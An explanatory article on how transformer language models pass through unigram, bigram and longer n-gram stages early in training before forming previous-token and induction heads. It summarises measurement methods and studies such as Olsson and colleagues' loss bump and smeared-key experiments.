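# How transformers learn n-gram prediction and then induction heads during training

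## What n-gram predictors and induction heads are, and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

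Transformers tend to learn prediction methods in a recognisable order. Early in training, their predictions follow the overall frequencies of words and short phrases. Later, they form attention heads that link each token to the previous one, and then induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the same text. Researchers have recorded versions of this sequence in language models and in small artificial tasks, and have asked what determines its timing and whether the later steps need the earlier ones.

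### Prediction, loss and n-grams

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss. The loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model's overall loss is the average over many predictions, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. One that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a fall of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is about 1.5 times as high.

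An n-gram predictor is a simple rule that predicts the next token from only the previous n − 1 tokens. A unigram predictor uses no previous tokens, so it gives the same probabilities at every position. A bigram predictor uses one previous token, and a trigram predictor uses two.

The counts for such a rule can come from the training corpus or from the current text, and the two sources can give different predictions. Corpus statistics are token frequencies over the whole training set, and the model stores them in its weights. In-context statistics are frequencies within the text the model is currently reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training corpus contains "Mr" 10,000 times, followed 400 times by "Smith" and once by "Dursley". A corpus bigram table then gives "Smith" a probability of 4 percent after "Mr", and "Dursley" 0.01 percent, whatever the document. Suppose the model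 then reads a novel in which "Mr" has occurred three times, each time before "Dursley". The in-context counts favour "Dursley", so an induction head predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mr", while the corpus table still predicts "Smith".

Predictions based on in-context counts can also be wrong. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

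The experiments on training order contain two n-gram sequences that are easy to confuse. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a small language model's predictions with the bigram frequencies of its training data. The model learned these corpus statistics well before it had induction heads. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained models on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and kept changing the chain's rules so that memorised frequencies were useless. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes how those models moved from uniform guesses to in-context unigram counts and then to in-context bigram counts. In that last stage a statistical variety of induction head makes the predictions,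 so the bigram stage does not precede induction heads as it does in the language model.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and keeps one such vector at every position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any position is the sum of the original token's vector and all earlier layers' outputs at that position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one number per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

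In a standard transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream.

A head does two things, with separate sets of weights. Its query-key part determines where the head looks. The vector at the current position i yields a query, the vectors at i and at all earlier positions yield keys, and the match between the query and the key at position j sets the attention weight A(i, j). The weights for any one position i add up to 1. The output-value part determines what the head copies. It transforms the vector x(j) at each attended position, and the head writes the weighted sum into the stream at position i:

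output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W · x(j), summed over all positions j up to i,

where W stands for the head's output-value weights. The separation has a practical use. If a researcher records the attention weights and then holds them fixed, the logits of a transformer without MLPs become a linear function of its input tokens, and it becomes possible to read much of its behaviour directly from its weights.

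### What attention-only models of zero, one and two layers can represent

Elhage and colleagues used this property to analyse transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. They began with a zero-layer model, which converts each token into a vector and that vector directly into logits. No information moves between positions, so the model can predict the next token only from the current one, and the best it can do is reproduce the corpus bigram table. Every deeper transformer has the same direct path from input to output, which tends to supply bigrams that no broader rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

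One layer of attention adds skip-trigrams, which are patterns of the form "A … B C" where an earlier token A and the current token B together change the probability that C comes next. For example, in "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". The head's attention depends on both "keep" and "in", but the output it produces from attending to "keep" depends only on "keep". A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in real one-layer models.

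The list of skip-trigrams is a simplification, even for a one-layer model. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a high weight on one earlier token leaves less for the others and can block their effect. The head's output can therefore depend on combinations of earlier tokens that no single skip-trigram describes.

Most heads in these one-layer models copy. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads tended to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to, according to a test on their output-value weights. This is a crude use of context. Once "Dursley" has appeared, a copying head can make the model more likely to predict it again, but only at places where learned corpus statistics make "Dursley" a plausible next token. The head cannot use the fact that "Dursley" came after "Mr" the last time.

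A second layer removes that restriction, because its heads can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and distinguish cases in which the earlier head's output feeds the later head's queries, keys or values. In the two-layer model they analyzed, the important link was from a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends from each position to the one just before it, to the keys of several induction heads in the second. These induction heads worked even on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues later corrected the paper after finding a software bug that had hidden some of the composition. Two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the link to the previous-token head still held.

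### The induction circuit on "a b c a b"

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two-head circuit with the sequence "a b c a b". A model that continues the pattern should predict "c" next.

The previous-token head acts first. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. After this step, the stream at position 3 encodes both its own token, "c", and the preceding token, "b".

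The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, the final "b", it forms a query from the current token's identity. Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the query "b" matches positions whose preceding token was "b".

| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Match with the query "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | no |
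| 2 | b | preceded by a | no |
| 3 | c | preceded by b | yes |
| 4 | a | preceded by c | no |
| 5 | b | preceded by a | no |

The head therefore attends to position 3. Position 2 holds the earlier "b" but does not match, because its key records the token before it. The output-value part then reads the token at position 3, "c", and writes it into the stream at position 5 in a form that raises the logit of "c". No step depends on what the tokens mean, so the same weights would complete "x y z x y" with "z".

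The trace also shows why the circuit normally needs two layers. The induction head must choose a position by the token that came before it, but a head's attention weight depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. In the first layer, those vectors contain the tokens themselves and possibly their positions, but nothing about neighbouring tokens. An earlier layer has to add the preceding token's identity to the vector, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. Aoyama and colleagues cite theoretical work that supports this limit, finding that a single layer can perform the task only if the size of its vectors grows exponentially. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, one-layer models learned induction.

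Real heads only approximate this scheme. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how closely they follow it in two-layer models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Scherlis replaced a head's actual attention with an idealised pattern and compared the result with deleting the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99 percent of the increase in loss that deleting the head would cause. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token of the text, avoided about 65 percent. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 percent, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained by the simple rule.

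Induction heads in large models can follow the rule even more loosely. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the usual tests for induction on random tokens and also align sentences with their translations. These heads attend to the word in one language that corresponds to the next word in the other.

### Scores for following a model through training

Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, during training and compute the same scores on each one to find when n-gram prediction and induction heads develop. Some scores compare the model's predictions with a reference, and others describe the behaviour of individual attention heads.

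For corpus bigrams, Hoogland and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the training data's bigram frequencies and the model's output:

bigram score = −Σ q(u | t) · ln p(u), summed over all tokens u.

Here t is the current token, q(u | t) is the share of cases in which u follows t in the training data, and p(u) is the model's probability for u. The score is lowest when the model reproduces the bigram table exactly, and it rises again once the model uses more context, so its minimum marks when the model most resembles a bigram predictor. For longer phrases, they take 1,000 common n-grams of length n and divide the model's loss at position n of ordinary text by its loss on the last token of those n-grams. A rising ratio means the model is improving faster on the common phrases than on text in general. Both scores measure only the model's outputs, so they don't show which components produce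 those outputs.

The previous-token score of a head is its average attention to the position just before the current one. For a text of n tokens,

previous-token score = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n.

Olsson and colleagues compute the previous-token score on ordinary text. Hoogland and colleagues use random tokens and only the last position of each sequence, so a head cannot score well merely because it attends strongly between certain pairs of words. Neither version shows whether a later head uses the information that the previous-token head moves. One-layer models also contain heads that attend to the previous token, but these cannot be part of an induction circuit. To establish that connection, researchers must also use the weights to measure how strongly the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output.

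The prefix-matching score is the standard test for induction heads. The researcher generates N random tokens, repeats the same sequence once, and measures how much a head attends, during the repeat, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. In the notation of *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026),

prefix-matching score = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − N + 1), summed over i = N + 1, …, 2N − 1.

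With N = 3 and the sequence "a b c a b c", the score is the average of the attention from the second "a" to the first "b" and from the second "b" to the first "c". The tokens are random so that corpus statistics can't explain a high score. The details of the measurement differ between papers. Fittschen and colleagues use sequences of 128 tokens, for which a head that spread its attention at random would score about 0.008. They count a head as an induction head above 0.3 and as a previous-token head above 0.5. Hoogland and colleagues describe their version as attention to the earlier copy of the current token. Taken literally, that would give a high score to a head that attends to the earlier copy but not to the token after it, so their scores may not be comparable with those from other papers.

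Prefix matching describes only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is sufficient on its own because nearly all heads can copy to some degree. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports evidence against that view. A method for finding the training examples that promote induction worked less well when it scored only a head's attention and not its output.

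The choice matters little in small models, where Aoyama and colleagues found that the two properties are closely associated. In large models it can change the number of induction heads severalfold. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and classed as induction heads those in the top 5 percent on both scores. About 51 heads met each criterion, but only 7 met both, slightly more than the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. The copying test may partly explain this because, as Aoyama and colleagues point out, it measures a head's direct effect on the logits and omits any effect that reaches the output through later layers. The translation head in Olsson and colleagues' large model is consistent with this explanation. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying,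 and they suspect that later layers process its output further.

Performance on random tokens also shows what a head can do, which may differ greatly from what it usually does. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveyed a 7-billion-parameter model's attention on ordinary prose and found that classic induction, which matches a single token, accounted for less than 2 percent of that attention. Tokens that followed a longer match attracted more attention than tokens that followed a one-token match. A small share of attention can still strongly affect particular predictions, but a high prefix-matching score does not establish that it does.

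The in-context learning score measures the whole model. If L(k) is the average loss on the k-th token of a text, then

in-context learning score = L(500) − L(50).

A model with a loss of 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th has a score of −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context, though some papers reverse the sign. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

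Because the score is the difference between the losses at two positions, it hides improvements that affect both equally. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, so this advantage largely cancels out. The score can even improve when a model gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from small models (ablation), removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted from either context or general knowledge. Damaging the model's general knowledge raises the loss early in a text, but later on the context makes up for part of the damage, so the gap between the two positions widens. The score also can't show which mechanism produced a gain, since simple copying heads make later tokens easier to predict too.

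The choice of score also affects when a change appears to happen. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how often a model's top prediction correctly completed a repeated random sequence. In a model with 125 million parameters, this accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy depends only on the top-ranked token, so it stays the same even if the correct token climbs from 50,257th to second. Small differences in timing between two curves are therefore weak evidence about which development came first, unless the scores respond to change in the same way.

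### Why the order of learning is evidence

Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a different circuit that produces the same behaviour as the one traced above. In that circuit, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves the copy's position. A later head shifts this position forward by one and attends there. Both circuits would score highly on prefix matching, and other measurements of a finished network may also fit several mechanisms equally well. The order in which the parts appear during training can help distinguish the two circuits, because one cannot work until a previous-token head exists and the position-based circuit does not need one.

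## Language models follow longer and longer n-grams early in training

A language model's predictions change in a regular order well before it has induction heads. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture, each with different starting weights and a different ordering of the training text. They had the checkpoints continue 100 passages. After 100 training steps (weight updates), 99.8 percent of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 percent of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models could usually finish a sentence coherently.

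These samples look like the output of a unigram predictor, then of a predictor that uses slightly more context. Chang and colleagues checked this by building n-gram tables from the training text and comparing them with the models on a million tokens of new text. The models' log-probabilities correlated most strongly with the unigram table at about step 1,000. Their correlations with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram tables peaked later, in that order. The five copies were most similar at the unigram peak, then diverged until they neared the 5-gram peak, when they began to converge again, so they seem to have moved beyond bigrams in somewhat different ways.

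### The same order across sizes, training texts and architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, repeated the comparison on 1,418 model checkpoints. Most are transformers, but two groups use architectures without attention heads, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). Both read text in order and carry information forward in a fixed-size running summary.

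| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Runs per size | Training text | Tokens per step | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 up to 410 million, 1 above | The Pile | 2 million | 143,000 |
| Open-GPT2 | transformer | 117 and 345 million | 4 | OpenWebText | 0.5 million | 400,000 |
| Parc-Pythia | transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5 million | 4,000 |
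| Parc-Mamba | state-space | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5 million | 4,000 |
| Parc-RWKV | recurrent | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5 million | 4,000 |

Michaelov and colleagues trained the three Parc groups themselves and gave them the same text in the same order, so that little except the architecture differed. The test set for the correlations consisted of 77,999 words, each in a web sentence that occurs in neither training corpus. For every word they computed n-gram probabilities for n = 1 to 5 from the corpus on which the model had trained. The trigram estimate for a word w after the words u and v, for example, is

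p(w | u v) = count(u v w) / count(u v).

If "u v w" never occurs in the corpus, the estimate becomes 0.4 times the bigram estimate p(w | v), and if "v w" never occurs either, the estimate uses only the frequency of w. They then correlated the logs of these estimates with the model's log-probabilities at each checkpoint.

The correlations peaked in the same order in every group of models. As the models' predictions became more correlated with longer n-grams, they became less correlated with shorter ones. By the end of training, small models matched the longer n-grams about as well as large models did, but their predictions remained closer to those of unigrams and bigrams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace those simple predictions with better ones.

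The timing varied more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but the larger Open-GPT2 model went through it later than the smaller one. The models trained on OpenWebText needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step covered only a quarter as much text. After step 512, the Pythia checkpoints in the study fall at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, so the timing of a peak is known only to within a factor of about two.

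Neither steps nor tokens therefore work as a common measure of training progress across models, but loss may do better. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) examines when Pythia models learn particular facts, and finds that loss on held-out text aligns models of different sizes more accurately than training step does. In the two smallest models it covers, corpus unigrams best predict early progress on these facts, and bigrams and trigrams gradually become the best predictors.

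### What "98 percent of the variance" means

Michaelov and colleagues also asked how much of a model's behaviour a few simple quantities can explain together. At each checkpoint they fitted a linear regression to the model's log-probabilities:

ln p_model(w) ≈ c + b₁ · ln p₁(w) + b₅ · ln p₅(w) + b_s · s(w).

Here p₁ is the word's unigram probability, p₅ is its 5-gram probability given the four preceding words, and s is its semantic similarity to the context, measured as the cosine between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. Each word has a fixed vector from fastText, an older method for learning word meanings.

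R², the proportion of variance in the model's log-probabilities that the regression explains, peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, at the checkpoint where the unigram coefficient b₁ was largest. The figure of 98 percent therefore describes a model early in training, when its predictions depend mostly on word frequency. R² then dropped sharply before levelling off, though it stayed at or above 0.5 even in the largest models. It dropped most in the largest Pythia models, which began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks over the same period. By then, their predictions must have depended on much that these three quantities leave out.

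R² measures whether the model gives relatively high and low probabilities to the same words as the regression, so a high R² also does not guarantee that the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that exaggerated every difference in word frequency by the same factor would still fit perfectly, because the coefficient b₁ would absorb the factor.

At first, b₁ climbs from near zero while b₅ stays flat or dips slightly below zero. Then b₁ falls and b₅ rises, and finally both settle. Because b₁ remains positive, Michaelov and colleagues conclude that trained models still give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram table warrants. But some of this extra probability may make predictions better, because many five-word phrases occur only a few times even in a huge corpus, and a good predictor would adjust these unreliable counts using the word's overall frequency.

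### Separating the n-gram orders

The five correlation curves are not five independent measurements. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a bigram log-probability contains the unigram one:

ln p(w | v) = ln p(w) + PMI(w; v).

The last term, the pointwise mutual information, is ln [p(w | v) / p(w)], and measures how much the previous word v changes the probability of w. Suppose that "Smith" makes up 0.02 percent of a corpus but 4 percent of the words after "Mr". Its bigram log-probability of −3.2 is the sum of −8.5 for its overall frequency and 5.3 for the effect of "Mr". A trigram log-probability adds a third term for the effect of the word before v. The predictions of a model that uses only word frequencies will therefore also correlate with the bigram, trigram and 5-gram tables.

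The overlap is large, with a correlation of 0.63 between a token's log-frequency and its 5-gram log-probability in Chang and colleagues' data. The 0.4 rule adds to the overlap in Michaelov and colleagues' tables, since many of their 5-gram estimates are based on shorter phrases. Their regression partly corrects for this overlap. The flat b₅ in the first phase indicates that the early correlation with 5-grams came from word frequency. But the regression includes only unigrams and 5-grams, so it cannot isolate what the models learned at the bigram, trigram and 4-gram peaks.

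Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) had already taken a different approach in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated sequences from the unigram and bigram tables of The Pile and measured the Pythia models' loss on them. Each token in the unigram sequences is independent, so expecting "the" after "of" doesn't help a model and often increases its loss. The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigrams and then for bigrams, and rose again until about step 1,000. This rise is better evidence than a falling correlation because it means the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the generated text did not contain.

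After about step 1,000 the loss fell a second time, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was the same at every position in a sequence. Later in training, it was lower at later positions, as it would be if the model were estimating n-gram frequencies from the sequence itself. Signs of this appeared by step 1,000 for unigram text but only after step 8,000 for bigram text, the same order that Edelman and colleagues found in models trained on Markov chains. The first drop in loss therefore probably came from learning corpus statistics, and the second from using in-context statistics.

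Both of these studies count only adjacent words, but language also has patterns among words that are not adjacent. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) included these patterns in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* by making altered copies of TinyStories, a dataset of short stories. Each copy preserves interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, which can be anywhere in the text. To make the copies, the researchers trained simplified transformers in which the number of layers limits how many tokens can interact (n layers allow up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens), then used these models to resample real stories one token at a time.

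They then trained a four-layer BERT-type model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, on the original stories and tested it on the copies. Its loss was the same on all of them until about step 6,000. The loss barely fell after step 10,000 on the 3-token copy, stopped falling after about step 30,000 on the 9-token copy, and was still falling at step 100,000 on the 33-token copy. A small GPT-type model trained to predict the next token showed the same ordering in fewer steps, and its loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps.

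Loss levelled off on Rende and colleagues' simplest copy but rose on Belrose and colleagues' simplest texts. The results are compatible because the simplest copy already includes three-token interactions, and Belrose and colleagues also found no rise on text generated from trigrams. Rende and colleagues made each copy by resampling a real story, and they acknowledge that some of the story's more complex structure may have survived.

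### A bigram predictor inside the network

All these tests measure only outputs, so evidence about the mechanism has to come from the weights. Chang and colleagues note that a model can give a token the same probability at two points in training for different reasons, first because the token is common and later because it fits the context.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a part of the network that makes bigram predictions on its own. They froze the weights of trained GPT-2 and Pythia models and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. They trained the mask so that the remaining subnetwork's predictions would match the corpus bigram table, with a penalty for each weight kept. The mask did not apply to the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix or the normalisation weights. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation between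 the full network's per-token losses and the bigram table's was 0.63. It was 0.96 for a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the maskable weights. In all the models, whatever their size, agreement stopped improving once the subnetwork had roughly 10 million weights.

The first layer's MLP contained the largest share of the selected weights. A bigram predictor fits there because it needs no information from other positions. In attention-only models, the direct path from embedding to unembedding supplies the bigrams, but this account does not fully carry over to models with MLPs. When Chang and Bergen kept only that path in the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation with the bigram table was 0.63, no better than the complete network's.

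Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because a search over hundreds of millions of weights may construct a bigram predictor that the model never uses. Chang and Bergen found one with a correlation of 0.90 in a Pythia network with random weights. When they gave the random network the trained embeddings and unembeddings, the correlation rose to 0.99, so these must contain much of the bigram information.

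Their ablations are more persuasive. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model raised its loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights selected to preserve the model's full behaviour. The damaged models repeated a single frequent token. Removing equally many random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The bigram subnetwork is therefore essential to prediction, but the ablation doesn't show that the intact model first computes a bigram prediction and then refines it, and Chang and Bergen do not claim this.

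The subnetworks also show that the model retains bigram information even as its output's correlation with bigram predictions falls. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the subnetwork matched the bigram table best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model did. The model evidently kept learning bigrams after its output had begun to move away from them. The bigram information later became less compact. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.95 at step 4,000 but only 0.92 at the end of training, perhaps because some of those weights had been adapted to other uses.

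*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that this early stage can also leave lasting errors. It compares the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", so a bigram predictor strongly favours the wrong sentence. The paper hypothesizes that OPT, an open model from Meta, acquires some wrong preferences of this kind while it behaves like a bigram predictor and never fully corrects them. This remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to change the misleading bigram frequencies in the training text and see whether the errors disappear.

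### The same order without attention

Mamba and RWKV went through the same sequence of n-gram peaks as the transformers. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of Michaelov and colleagues' 18 Parc models correlated at 0.93 or more at any given step, both between architectures and between runs of the same architecture. Attention heads therefore cannot explain why models follow unigrams before bigrams and bigrams before trigrams. All three architectures shared the training text, the next-token objective and gradient descent, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the objective may be the decisive factor.

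A calculation in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) indicates how the text and the objective could produce bigram predictions almost at once. It considers a transformer whose output weights start at zero, so that it initially gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. The gradient of the loss depends on the difference between what came next and what the model predicted. Averaged over the training text, the first update to the output weights for token j is proportional to

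αⱼ · (Pⱼ − 1/V),

where αⱼ is the frequency of token j and Pⱼ lists how often each token follows it. This is a row of the bigram table, scaled so that common tokens change fastest. Attention contributes nothing at this point, because its own value weights are still zero. The calculation does not explain why real models pass through a unigram stage first.

Rende and colleagues offer a reason why more complex patterns take longer. They analyse a two-layer version of their simplified transformer in which each token is a single number xⱼ and the prediction for a hidden token is

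y = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ(Σₖ bⱼₖxₖ)².

The first sum captures pairwise relations between the hidden token and each visible one. The second captures relations among three tokens and requires the weights b from the earlier layer. If those weights start near zero, their gradient is also near zero, because it is proportional to b. The weights a don't have this problem and start learning immediately. When the data contain three-token patterns, small values of b can grow, but only after a delay. The equation comes from a simplified form of attention, but the same delay could arise in any network that represents complex patterns by multiplying small weights together.

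The next-token objective may not be essential either. Rende and colleagues trained a BERT-type model to fill in hidden tokens, and it also learned simple interactions first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had earlier found that image classifiers first use the means and covariances of their inputs and only later more complex statistics. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of such statistics for text. The common cause may therefore be gradient descent on data in which simple regularities already reduce the loss a great deal.

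The two-layer transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied learned common bigrams and then longer phrases before its previous-token and induction heads formed, as *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarises. That order alone is little reason to think that the heads depend on the earlier n-gram stages, because Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention heads, go through those stages too. The evidence from Mamba and RWKV is limited to models of 130 and 169 million parameters that trained on about 2 billion tokens.

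## The loss bump and the sudden appearance of induction heads

After the n-gram stages, the next large change in a transformer is that some of its attention heads become induction heads. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, first noticed this change as a small bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. Catherine Olsson led the investigation that followed, and in March 2022 she and her colleagues published an analysis of 34 models. They found that during the bump, induction heads form and models become much better at using context.

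Most of the 34 models were small transformers with one to six layers, some with attention only and some with MLPs as well. Each small model trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the researchers saved 200 evenly spaced checkpoints of each. The training text mixed web pages, books and computer code, but a second set of small models trained only on books. The study also covered six "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. These had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, with the number of training steps roughly doubling from one to the next. Every model had a single training run.

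### What changed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

In every model with more than one layer, several measurements changed together early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. After this window, the models' loss kept falling past around the 50th token of a text, where it had previously levelled off. The in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, was less than 0.15 nats in magnitude before the window. It was about −0.4 nats afterwards and stayed there for the rest of training. According to Olsson and colleagues, more than 75 percent of the final in-context learning formed in the window. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly over the same period.

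The bump is a stretch in which the training loss falls more steeply than it did just before. Normally the loss falls more and more slowly, and this was the only part of the curve that broke the pattern. The curve averages over many kinds of prediction, so progress in one narrow skill, such as arithmetic, would hardly show, and a visible bump implies a widespread change. Changes can also happen while the curve stays smooth, because most transitions are too small to appear in the overall loss, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

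Olsson and colleagues also recorded every checkpoint's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, and reduced these lists of losses to the two dimensions along which they varied most. On a plot of these two dimensions, each model's path through training turned sharply in the window, which means the model had begun to improve on different tokens than before. In the Harry Potter passage, most of the changes in loss were on repeated text.

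Unlike the deeper models, the one-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and their in-context learning never developed much. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump. These results fit the idea that induction heads caused the change, since an induction circuit normally needs two layers. However, one-layer models may differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

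The main account places the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the technical details place it at about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Two training settings were also scheduled to change around then. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was reduced at about 5 billion. Neither can explain the bump by itself, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump. The rising learning rate could still have affected the timing. Olsson and colleagues did not explain why the change happens when it does, but Aoyama and colleagues later studied this question.

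### The wider hypothesis and the evidence for it

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Literal copying is unlikely to explain that much, so the hypothesis relies on a looser form of induction. When the current token is A, the head attends to the token B* that followed an earlier token A* with a similar meaning to A, and makes a token similar to B* a more likely prediction.

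They offered six arguments and rated each one separately for small and large models. The table shows their ratings for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| An architectural change that makes induction easier shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
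| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | no experiment |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | no rating | no rating | plausibility |
| The mechanism should improve predictions late in a text | weak, mechanistic | no rating | no rating |
| Small and large models look alike on all the measurements | no rating | no rating | analogy |

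The architectural change and the removal of heads are the only causal evidence, because only they intervene on the model. The ratings are higher for the weaker claim that induction heads produce some in-context learning. In both types of small model, this claim has strong evidence from removing heads and from how the heads work. An induction head that finds earlier examples and copies what came next has more examples to draw on as the text gets longer, so it should help more at later positions.

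The timing coincides across dozens of models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a common cause is possible. During this window, a model might be learning to pass information between heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible and might also produce other mechanisms that use context. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative explanation for larger models, because they have more heads available for such mechanisms.

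*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a cleaner test in a toy model, reducing the behaviour of a two-layer transformer on an artificial task to 19 quantities. Three of these, which together make up an induction head, grew large as the loss dropped. When the other 16 were removed, the head still emerged, slightly sooner. In this model, the drop in loss needed no other mechanism, but language offers many more uses for context than the artificial task does.

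### The smeared-key experiment

To test the causal claim in language models, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction no longer required two layers. In the modified models, "smeared keys" can do the previous-token head's work. Each position's key becomes a mixture of its own key and the previous position's:

new key(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1).

The mixing weight s lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own s during training. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same. The value vectors do not change, so a head that attends to position j still copies the token at j.

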